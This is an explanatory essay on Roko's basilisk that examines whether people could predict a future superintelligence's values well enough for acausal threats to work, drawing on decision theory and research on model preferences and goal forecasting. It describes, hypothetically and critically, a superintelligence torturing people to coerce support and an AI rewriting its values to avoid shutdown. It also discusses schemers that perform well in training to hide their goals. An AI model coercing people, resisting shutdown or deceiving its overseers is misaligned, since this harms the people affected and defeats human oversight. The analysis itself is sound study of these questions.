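# Can present agents know a future superintelligence's values well enough to anticipate its threats?

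## How a threat from an agent that does not yet exist is supposed to work

Threats ordinarily require communication. A blackmailer writes a letter, the victim reads it, and the blackmailer later sees whether the money arrived. In July 2010 a contributor to an internet forum argued that a threat might work without any message. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might one day punish people for what they failed to do before it existed. If people today can work out that it would, they have a reason to act differently now, and the superintelligence has influenced its own past without sending anything back in time.

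An argument of this type is called an *acausal incentive argument*. It involves a *present agent*, a person now who reasons about what a future superintelligence would do to them, and a *future agent*, the superintelligence. The present agent learns of the threat only by reasoning about what the future agent would want and do, so the threat can be no more credible than that reasoning. Most of the people who first read the 2010 argument rejected it, but it grew out of a respectable puzzle, and without that puzzle it is hard to see why anyone took the argument seriously.

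### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it with the usual figures. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has correctly predicted 99% of such choices has already forecast this one, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Nobody can now change what the boxes contain.

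| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box rests on the predictor's accuracy. Someone who takes only the opaque box finds it full 99% of the time, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Someone who takes both finds it full 1% of the time, which is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box is worth more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

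The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in the opaque box or already absent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets out the calculation. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is empty, taking one box is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which is exactly $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. This calculation uses the same *p* for both choices because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The calculation that favors taking one box differs only in letting *p* depend on the agent's choice.

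Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. It weighs each outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts this with dependence that is "merely evidential". A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes. The older rival, evidential decision theory, recommends the act one would be gladdest to learn one had chosen, which here is taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal decision theorists typically leave with $1,000, while those who take one box leave with a million. The standard reply is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that this is not a reason to become irrational.

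In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. He defends the causal view by considering how a predictor could work. With present-day technology, a predictor could exploit statistical patterns in people and be accurate enough for the expected-value calculation to favor taking one box, but Neal thinks it plain that one should still take both. He argues that near-perfect prediction, however, would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. Because a simulated participant's choice determines whether the box gets filled, causal decision theory itself then recommends taking one box, on Neal's account.

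### Logical decision theories

Another group of theories recommends taking one box even when the agent has no doubt about who is choosing. Their shared rule, as stated on LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, is "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." The agent considers what would follow if its way of reasoning produced one decision or another everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it.

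Yudkowsky and Soares explain the rule with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two people who reason in exactly the same way. The twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal decision theorist notes that her choice cannot affect her twin's, and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. She defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An agent who follows a logical decision theory notes that her twin is going through the same reasoning and will make the same choice, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

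Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads one display can infer the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*: two physical systems compute the same function, so the behaviour of both depends on its output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning, and that model plays the role of the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not eliminate it.

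An outcome can correlate with a decision without depending on it. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical arterial lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she gives up a pleasure for nothing, since the lesion contains no model of her and does not respond to how she reasons. Their theory recommends smoking here and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It therefore matters whether someone has modelled an agent's decision or has only noticed what correlates with it.

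The family has three well-known members. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory. The cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory, which in its standard form selects a whole policy (a rule assigning an action to every possible observation) rather than one act at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. None of the three is complete. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives, without explaining how to work out what would then be probable. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as an open problem.

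### Trades and threats without contact

If two agents can cooperate because each predicts the other, they might be able to do so across any distance in space or time. Alignment Forum's *Acausal trade* defines acausal trade as two agents each working out what the other would like and doing it, so that both end up better off. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. In the article's toy example, one agent's goals mostly require time and the other's mostly require space, and neither knows which kind of environment it will find itself in. If each is disposed to work for the other when it lands in the environment that suits the other's goals, both do better on average than if each had pursued its own goals wherever it landed. Each cooperates without a contract because it expects the other to have predicted whether it would.

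The agents need not resemble each other or want the same things, which makes this more ambitious than the case of the twins. They do have to estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists and what that partner would do. The same article allows for an asymmetric version in which one agent exists later than the other. People can then causally affect the later agent, since what they do now shapes the world it inherits, but it cannot causally affect them.

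An *acausal promise* is a conditional reward that the present agent learns of only by reasoning about the future agent. An *acausal threat* is the same thing with a punishment instead of a reward. According to LessWrong's wiki, an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise when keeping it is no longer convenient can also bind itself to carry out a threat when doing so leaves it worse off.

### Roko's argument

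A LessWrong user called Roko published the forum post in July 2010. Its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", referred to his post from the day before, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, which dealt with the social disadvantages of giving very large sums to unusual causes. The cause he had in mind was reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

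The future agent in Roko's argument is benevolent, though retellings often omit this. Yudkowsky had sketched an ideal for a safe superintelligence called *coherent extrapolated volition*, a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue what humanity wants while leaving room for moral progress. Roko asked what a superintelligence built this way would do if it also reasoned acausally. It would want to have come into existence as early as possible, because people suffer and die every day that it is not there to help. Donations to reduce existential risk would have improved its chances of existing, and people would have donated more if they had expected punishment for holding back. Roko therefore suggested that such a superintelligence "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all of their disposable income. Precommitting means binding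 oneself in advance to a course of action.

The argument caused alarm for two reasons. The punishment would fall only on people who knew of the threat, since a threat cannot influence someone who has never thought of it. Roko added that people who had thought about this particular possibility would be likelier targets, because they had a better chance of reproducing the superintelligence's reasoning in their own heads. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, quotes more of the deleted post. There Roko imagined a future that is pleasant for everyone who had ignored the problem and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. He granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". If the donors had died by then, the superintelligence could punish simulations of them,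 so the threat also depends on people caring what happens to such copies.

Roko presented his argument as a reason never to build a superintelligence of this kind, as Bensinger (2015) stresses in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, and not as a way to raise money. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than donations, Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He also proposed a way out for worried donors. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality. Roko thought that a donor who bought a ticket and firmly resolved to give away the winnings would therefore have met the superintelligence's terms for the price of the ticket.

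Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments from LessWrong within hours and banned the subject there for about five years. He called Roko an idiot for publishing something that might harm readers if any version of it worked. The ban made the argument famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile whose glance kills, and persuaded many outsiders that LessWrong's users believed the argument.

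According to LessWrong's wiki, the site's users generally did not accept Roko's argument. Commenters immediately objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to spend resources punishing people for past choices. Yudkowsky has since written that he never thought Roko's version was correct, but feared some unknown variant of it.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's wiki illustrates the mechanism of Roko's argument with a simpler case that leaves out the benevolence and the donations. Alice lives now, and Bob is an algorithm that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will one day exist. She therefore knows what he will do in either case, so it seems she should leave the money. If she does, Bob gets what he wants from someone who acted before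 he existed.

This reverses the roles in Newcomb's problem, where a human chooses after a powerful predictor has forecast that choice and acted on the forecast. Here Alice, the human, is the predictor. She forecasts what Bob will do and acts on her forecast, and Bob then has to decide how to respond to a choice he can no longer change.

This is why Bob's decision theory matters so much. Suppose he follows causal decision theory. By his turn, Alice has already either left the money or kept it, and rewarding or punishing her would use up resources without changing what she did, so he does neither. Alice can see this by reading his code, so she keeps her money. Now suppose he follows a timeless or updateless theory. He can recognise that Alice, so far as she models him accurately, in effect has a copy of his code in her head, and that their decisions are therefore correlated as the twins' are.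 If his algorithm punishes, Alice found that out when she read it. On this reasoning, the punishment can be worth the resources it uses, just as giving up $1,000 can be worth it to someone facing Newcomb's predictor.

Alice's payment would come before Bob's treatment of her, so an orthodox causal decision theorist in her position would pay if she were sure of Bob's code. Bob needs an unorthodox decision theory to make the threat, but Alice can respond to it without accepting that theory, as long as she believes the threat. Popular accounts have tended to get this backwards. The 2014 *Slate* article that brought the argument to a wide audience told readers they were safe if they did not accept the theories behind it.

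In the story, Alice can read in Bob's source code what he wants, what he requires of her, and whether he will really do as his rule prescribes. She is also certain that he will exist, so she has nothing to guess. No living person has the source code of a future superintelligence, so someone in Alice's position today would have to infer separately each thing that Alice reads in the code.

### The argument in five premises

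Written out for a present agent without the code, the acausal incentive argument has these premises:

1. Some superintelligence will exist.
2. The present agent can anticipate its *final values*, meaning what it wants for its own sake.
3. A definite *demand* follows from those values: something that the present agent would have to do to avoid the punishment.
4. The future agent would *follow through*, actually carrying out the punishment once the present agent's choice is past, and the present agent can foresee this.
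5. The expected penalty for refusing exceeds the cost of complying.

These premises imply that the present agent has reason to comply. The argument for an acausal promise is the same, with a reward in place of the punishment.

Some notation makes the fifth premise exact. Let *L* be how bad the punishment would be and *C* the burden of complying. Let *r* be the probability that the present agent suffers the punishment after refusing, and *s* the probability that they suffer it after complying. Complying is the better choice when (*r* − *s*) × *L* > *C*. It is easy to forget *s* because it is zero in the story of Alice and Bob. RationalWiki quotes a later comment in which Roko put the probability of the harm at something like 1 in 500. If *r* − *s* were 1/500, complying would be the better choice whenever the punishment was more than 500 times as bad as the burden of complying, and the punishment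 people had in mind was prolonged torture.

The natural reply to this argument is that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want. This doesn't challenge the first premise, since a superintelligence may well exist whatever it values. It is a different objection to each of the other four premises, and somebody could accept any one of these objections while rejecting the rest.

If the reply is aimed at premise 2, it means that people today cannot know the future agent's final values. They cannot tell whether it will care about human welfare, some quantity that its designers specified badly, or something that no human language has a word for.

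Even someone who knew the superintelligence's values would still have to work out what it would require of a particular person. Roko assumed that it would want what humanity wants, and concluded that it would require a person in 2010 to give all their disposable income. He then decided that buying a lottery ticket with the right intention would be enough. Another reader could start from the same benevolent values and conclude that they favoured slower, more careful work, or required nothing of private individuals. Learning more about the final values might not remove this doubt about premise 3.

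Premise 4 concerns whether the future agent would carry out its threat. Bob wants the same money whichever decision theory he follows, but whether he punishes depends on the theory. A present agent could therefore know both the values and the demand and still be unsure whether the punishment would ever come. Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that the threat fails mostly concern this question. The premise also requires that present people can tell that the agent would follow through, because otherwise the threat puts no pressure on them.

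Under premise 5, a present agent who is unsure of the future agent's values can still give some probability to a vengeful one. A terrible enough punishment may seem to outweigh a small probability, which is why the argument has a reputation as a version of Pascal's wager. But the same uncertainty leaves room for a future agent that would punish people for having complied. Any probability given to that agent is included in *s*, and so counts against complying.

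## What can be predicted about a superintelligence's final values

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, the thesis that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have any amount of that skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to fill the universe with paperclips. If Bostrom is right, a present agent can't meet premise 2 by working out what great wisdom recommends and concluding that a superintelligence would want it.

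Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have counting sand as its final goal, even though many people expect so clever a mind to notice that this is pointless. He draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs never motivate action without some desire. On Hume's view, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and not care. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still act on it efficiently, for example by scheduling his dental work for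 Tuesdays.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe and not only as mathematical ideals that no computer could run.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals a superintelligence could have, not how probable each one is. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. Good guesses can still be possible when the range of possibilities is wide. For example, almost any string of letters could be a surname, yet a person who guesses that a stranger in Seoul is named Kim will be right surprisingly often. If the thesis is true, a present agent cannot deduce a superintelligence's values from its intelligence, but might still infer something about them from knowing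 how people built it.

### Bostrom's three routes

Bostrom himself thinks that some prediction is possible, and he describes three ways to go about it.

*Predictability through design competence* applies when the builders can engineer a system that stably pursues the goal they choose. Anyone who knows who the builders will be and what they will want can then predict the system's goal before it exists. Roko relied on this when he assumed that the builders would aim for coherent extrapolated volition and succeed. This reasoning requires being right about who builds the superintelligence, which goal they choose, whether they manage to install it, and whether it then stays the same. A reader who was 70% confident about each of these, given that the earlier ones were right, would be about 24% confident in the predicted goal.

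Even if the builders succeed completely, a present agent might still be unable to anticipate the superintelligence's threats. Nobody has worked out what coherent extrapolated volition would recommend. A person could be certain that a superintelligence will follow it and still be unsure whether humanity, on reflection, would want anyone punished.

*Predictability through inheritance* applies to a superintelligence that begins as a copy of a human mind. Bostrom is thinking of whole brain emulation, a detailed software simulation of a particular brain. The copy might keep the original's motives even after engineers had enhanced it far beyond human ability, though he warns that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt those motives. The present agent would also need to know whose brain was copied, because people differ a good deal in how much they care about revenge.

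A vengeful superintelligence seems least strange if it inherits its motives from a scanned human brain. Bostrom lists resentment of free-riders among the motives one might expect in any intelligent social species, and Roko's superintelligence behaves much like someone who resents free-riders. But an artificial mind need not have that feeling at all. Today's leading AI systems are not made from scanned brains, though they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which may pass on some human motives more loosely.

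*Predictability through convergent instrumental reasons* requires no knowledge of the builders or the final values. It relies on Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, which states that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent with plans for the distant future is more likely to carry them out if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive. For similar reasons, it would want to keep its final goals unchanged, improve its own reasoning, develop better technology and acquire resources. These predictions become more reliable as the agent gets smarter, because a smarter agent is less likely to overlook a useful intermediate goal.

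Bostrom qualifies nearly every instrumental goal on his list. An agent with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that arrives late among powerful rivals may find no resources left to collect. The larger limitation for premise 2 is that these goals do not reveal an agent's final values. A superintelligence devoted to human flourishing and another devoted to calculating the digits of pi would both want energy and computers. Roko's argument would also need the list to include the goal of having come into existence sooner, and whether that goal belongs there is a question about what the agent would demand.

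### Knowing who will win

When Vernor Vinge wanted to write fiction about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell sent him a rejection that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to see this as a general difficulty with imagining minds greater than one's own. The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* uses his name for the state of mind in which an observer becomes less sure of a clever agent's next action and more sure of the eventual outcome.

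The article's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not do this, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any given turn, the observer has the same expectations about both programs' next move, yet expects to lose the game to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it found something the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

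In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a superintelligence will take, even knowing its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

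At most, this argument shows that no person can predict every decision correctly. A beginner at chess can predict Deep Blue's reply perfectly when it has only one legal move, and *Vingean uncertainty* allows for such exceptions in simple, closed domains. Yampolskiy also grants that people can predict a smarter system better than chance, can sometimes learn its final goals, and can often foresee its overall behaviour without predicting the steps in between. He ends by hoping for safer AI, if never perfectly safe AI, because "we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design".

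Both arguments are about what someone can foresee once they know the goal, so neither shows that final values are unknowable. Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would try to win because they had programmed it to. Hearing how strong it was would not have helped an observer who did not know the rules of chess make that prediction.

In Roko's argument, the superintelligence punishes people only as a means to having existed sooner. Vingean uncertainty makes an agent's means harder to predict than the outcome it achieves, so a present agent who knew the superintelligence's values exactly could still be wrong about whether torture was the best way to serve them.

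### An AI that rewrites its own values

All three routes become less useful if the superintelligence later changes what it wants. There is a well-known reason to think it would not. An AI that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead would have to judge the change by its present standard, the number of paperclips, and thumbtacks would do badly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, accept this reasoning and look for situations in which the change would pass the test. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and an agent's utility function is the rule that scores outcomes for it.)

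In one thought experiment, an AI that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but the programmers can work out that its future self would break the promise once it was safe. So the AI instead rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to what the programmers want, because it expects this to lead to more paperclips than being switched off would.

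Three conditions have to hold for such a change to make sense. The AI must expect to do better by the values it has now, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. Given these conditions, Miller and colleagues describe several uses for self-modification:

- **Bargaining.** Two agents have $100 to divide and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents have rewritten themselves this way, both go home with nothing.
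- **Threats.** An AI could make a costly punishment credible by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to breaking its word.
- **Resisting threats.** An AI that would hate giving in to blackmail, and can show that it would, is a poor target. The difficulty is to define blackmail so that it doesn't include a barista who won't hand over a latte until someone pays $3.95.

How much the AI changes its values would depend on its surroundings. An AI much more powerful than everyone else has no need to impress anyone and keeps its original values. An AI with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes, depending partly on how well it understood game theory. Miller and colleagues also imagine many evenly matched AIs, all on the edge of survival. They suppose that an AI gains more resources the larger the share *p* of its utility function that it devotes to influencing others. AIs with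 a lower *p* lose out to those with a higher *p*, so *p* rises towards 1 and the survivors end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever they wanted at the start.

They see this as a counterexample to the strong orthogonality thesis that almost any goal is compatible with almost any intelligence in every environment. It does not refute the weaker thesis that each combination is possible in some environment.

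If competition drives every superintelligence to the same values, a present agent could work out what competition favours without knowing anything about the builders. Premise 2 might then hold. Miller and colleagues give reasons for caution about this convergence, even on their own assumptions. The AIs might agree to cap *p*. Different values might win near a black hole and in the space between galaxies, or a stable population might contain both aggressive and passive types. The original goal would also probably keep some small weight.

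Prediction is harder in the intermediate case, with a few powerful rivals. A present agent would need to know the AI's original values, who it later made deals with, and what it gave up in each deal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser, each adopting half of the other's goal. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, then threatens war unless both adopt its values. They agree because, by their new values, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI has now voluntarily changed its values twice and detests paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. A careful AI could guard against this by refusing any later change that was bad by its original values, but its partners might then trust it less.

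Even if superintelligences' values fully converged, we could infer little about how one would treat people from its past. The values that win are those that influence rivals who can see them and can do the AI some harm, and nobody alive today can inspect the utility function of an AI that does not exist. Miller and colleagues deliberately leave aside which decision theory the AI would follow, so their account does not settle whether an accurate prediction made in advance could substitute for observation. They suggest that an AI might treat life on Earth in a way that signals its values to powerful strangers it expects to meet later, which could favour a reputation for kindness or for carrying out threats.

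### Measuring what current models prefer

Researchers can at least try to measure the values of existing AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

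They then tested whether a single scale of values could explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A big gap between the averages makes the choice nearly certain, and equal averages make it a coin toss. If one set of averages and variances predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting them, the preferences are coherent in the sense that matters here.

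Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Circular preferences, where a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Larger models also rated a gamble closer to the average rating of its possible outcomes, as an agent that maximises expected utility would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

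Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause. This result bears directly on premise 2. If the trend continued, someone could measure today's systems and extrapolate to a superintelligence.

The preferences on these scales were less reassuring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. These preferences would have been hard to predict from OpenAI's intentions.

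Critics have questioned whether the list describes GPT-4o at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares two scales for rating the value of lives in different countries. GPT-4o ranked nationalities on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently rated the lives as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. A model with no preference still has to answer A or B when those are the only options, so a slight lean in its answers can look like a value.

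The coherence has held up better, at least within this format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. Across all 28 combinations of model and subject, the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%. The paper also reports behavioural experiments, and its title refers to a gap between the preferences that models state and what moves them to act.

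Models may also be coherent on one kind of question but not on another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate numerical preferences, such as how much a person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result does not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it does make it risky to assume that a model applies one consistent set of values to everything it does.

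The bigger issue for a forecast is whether measured preferences last. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. The researchers stress that this does not show present models resisting changes to their values. In another experiment, they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training. If a research team can change a model's values that readily, a survey of today's models is weak evidence about the values of a system many rounds of training later.

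### Forecasting the goals of later systems

Another approach is to ask what values a given training process would tend to produce. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) does this for Agent-3, an imaginary system from the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. Agent-3 does the work of human research engineers ten times faster. Its developers train it mostly on computer tasks and a little on a written specification of how it should behave. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in its behaviour.

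| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Goals the developers intended, where these differ | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or scoring well in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, or instrumental goals that became final | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

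The columns add up to 250% or more because several kinds of goal can be prominent at once, so each forecaster expects, on average, about two and a half of the six to be prominent. All three also gave at least 80% to a system that follows one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. They disagree widely on particular rows, and Kokotajlo thinks it ten times as likely as Thomas does that reward will matter. Thomas gave his highest figure, 90%, both to each kind of mixture and to the row for goals nobody had thought to list separately. The numbers are guesses, and Kokotajlo calls the group "extremely uncertain".

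Kokotajlo describes a small experiment that shows why forecasting is so hard. Researchers trained a neural network to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes, always placing it near the top right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the network walked past it and headed for the corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right" had earned the same reward in training, so the network's behavior depended on which pattern was easier for it to learn. He considers predicting that "more an art than a science".

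Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the general principle in its behavioral selection model. People should expect an AI to have motivations that cause it to behave in ways that get those motivations selected. Several very different motivations fit this description. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes *fitness-seekers*, which want influence after training, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake, from *schemers*, which want that influence as a means to something else. Both would try to perform well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, and its good performance would reveal very little about which one.

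Both forecasts also stop well before a superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks that an AI's goals may be stable only in a normal range of situations and hard to predict outside it. His group also expects goals to change substantially within a single generation. In its scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its specification, while its successor, Agent-4, is driven by stand-ins for reward and by instrumental goals that have become final. Kokotajlo suggests that goals may change more slowly later in training, partly because the AI learns to perform well to protect them. But they could still change during use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that selfish, unambitious motivations could turn into coordinated, long-term ones as copies of the AI influence one another.

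### Future AIs are not random draws

People who think premise 2 is hopeless often make a counting argument. They say there are so many possible goals, and human values are such a small part of them, that any particular guess is almost sure to be wrong. Kokotajlo lists a version of this argument as a reason to expect "other" goals.

But nobody will create a superintelligence by picking at random from all possible minds. A reader's comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this objection to a related argument, that schemers are likely because there are so many more goals a schemer could have. The reader points out that counting goals proves nothing without some account of which goals a neural network tends to learn. Kokotajlo likewise observes that it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would acquire most of the specific goals in the "other" category.

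In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom argues more hopefully that we should be able to influence what superintelligences value, because we will create them or might even become them. He suggests drawing up a fairly short list of hypotheses, one for each value that many of the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence arrives. This is the design-competence route with a list instead of a single guess, so it still depends on the builders giving the superintelligence the values they intend.

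Human writing could narrow the range of final values a superintelligence is likely to have. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment in which models trained on documents about AI systems cheating for reward became more inclined to cheat. He speculates that future systems could take their goals from science fiction and other stereotypes about AI, if later training does not remove the effect. Those stereotypes now include a superintelligence that punishes people who failed to help it.

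So the counting argument fails, and a present agent can reasonably give some broad families of values far more probability than others. But Roko's argument requires a more specific prediction. Almost anyone would count "cares about human welfare" among the likely families, yet it includes both a superintelligence that would torture some people to save more and one that would never torture anyone.

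## Whether a definite demand follows from the values

Premise 3 is that a definite demand follows from the superintelligence's final values. One way to test this is to stipulate the values and see whether people then agree on what the demand would be.

### An AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes

Roko stipulated a superintelligence that follows coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky joked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that his account of this ideal would be out of date by late June of that year, then added a note that it had become out of date in two days. When he and Roko disagreed in 2010 about what such an AI would do, neither had a procedure for finding the answer.

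Roko reasoned from the cost of delay, which RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* puts at more than 150,000 deaths a day. If the AI adds up welfare as a utilitarian does, the suffering of some donors is a small price for all those lives. Roko's remedy was to aim for a safe AI with different values, "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

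Yudkowsky replied that no AI of this kind would punish people for failing to help it. According to LessWrong's wiki, he reasoned that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that faithfully carried out those values would avoid them. *Roko's basilisk* quotes him putting the probability at "~0" and saying that if he had expected some design to behave this way, he would have built a different AI.

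That remark exposes a problem with Roko's derivation. The threat is meant to improve the AI's chances of existing, but anyone who believes a design would torture people has a strong reason not to build it. Roko himself drew that conclusion. An AI that wanted to exist might do better if people could predict it would never punish them.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, although "~0" is more confidence than anyone can justify. Extrapolated volition allows for moral progress, so it could in principle differ from current views on punishment. Most people accept some punishment as a deterrent, but they generally expect the authorities to publish the law first and keep the penalty proportionate, and Roko's AI would do neither. Humanity's considered wishes would have to change a great deal, and in one particular direction, to endorse what Roko described.

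Even if the AI did punish people, it isn't clear what it would punish them for. Roko wrote that it might punish every informed donor who gave less than all of their disposable income, but he also guessed that the victims would be the less generous half. Someone who gives 60% when most donors give 10% could be punished under the first description but not the second.

A larger disagreement is whether the AI would want people to hurry. If a slower approach cut the risk of an AI killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people, by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. At 150,000 deaths a day, that is as many people as die in 533 days. Even on the generous assumption that the AI would prevent all of those deaths, a benevolent AI would want people to accept almost a year and a half of delay for that reduction in risk, and far more if it also cared about future generations.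 A reader who thinks that delay makes AI no safer would conclude from the same values that everyone should rush.

### A paperclip maximiser

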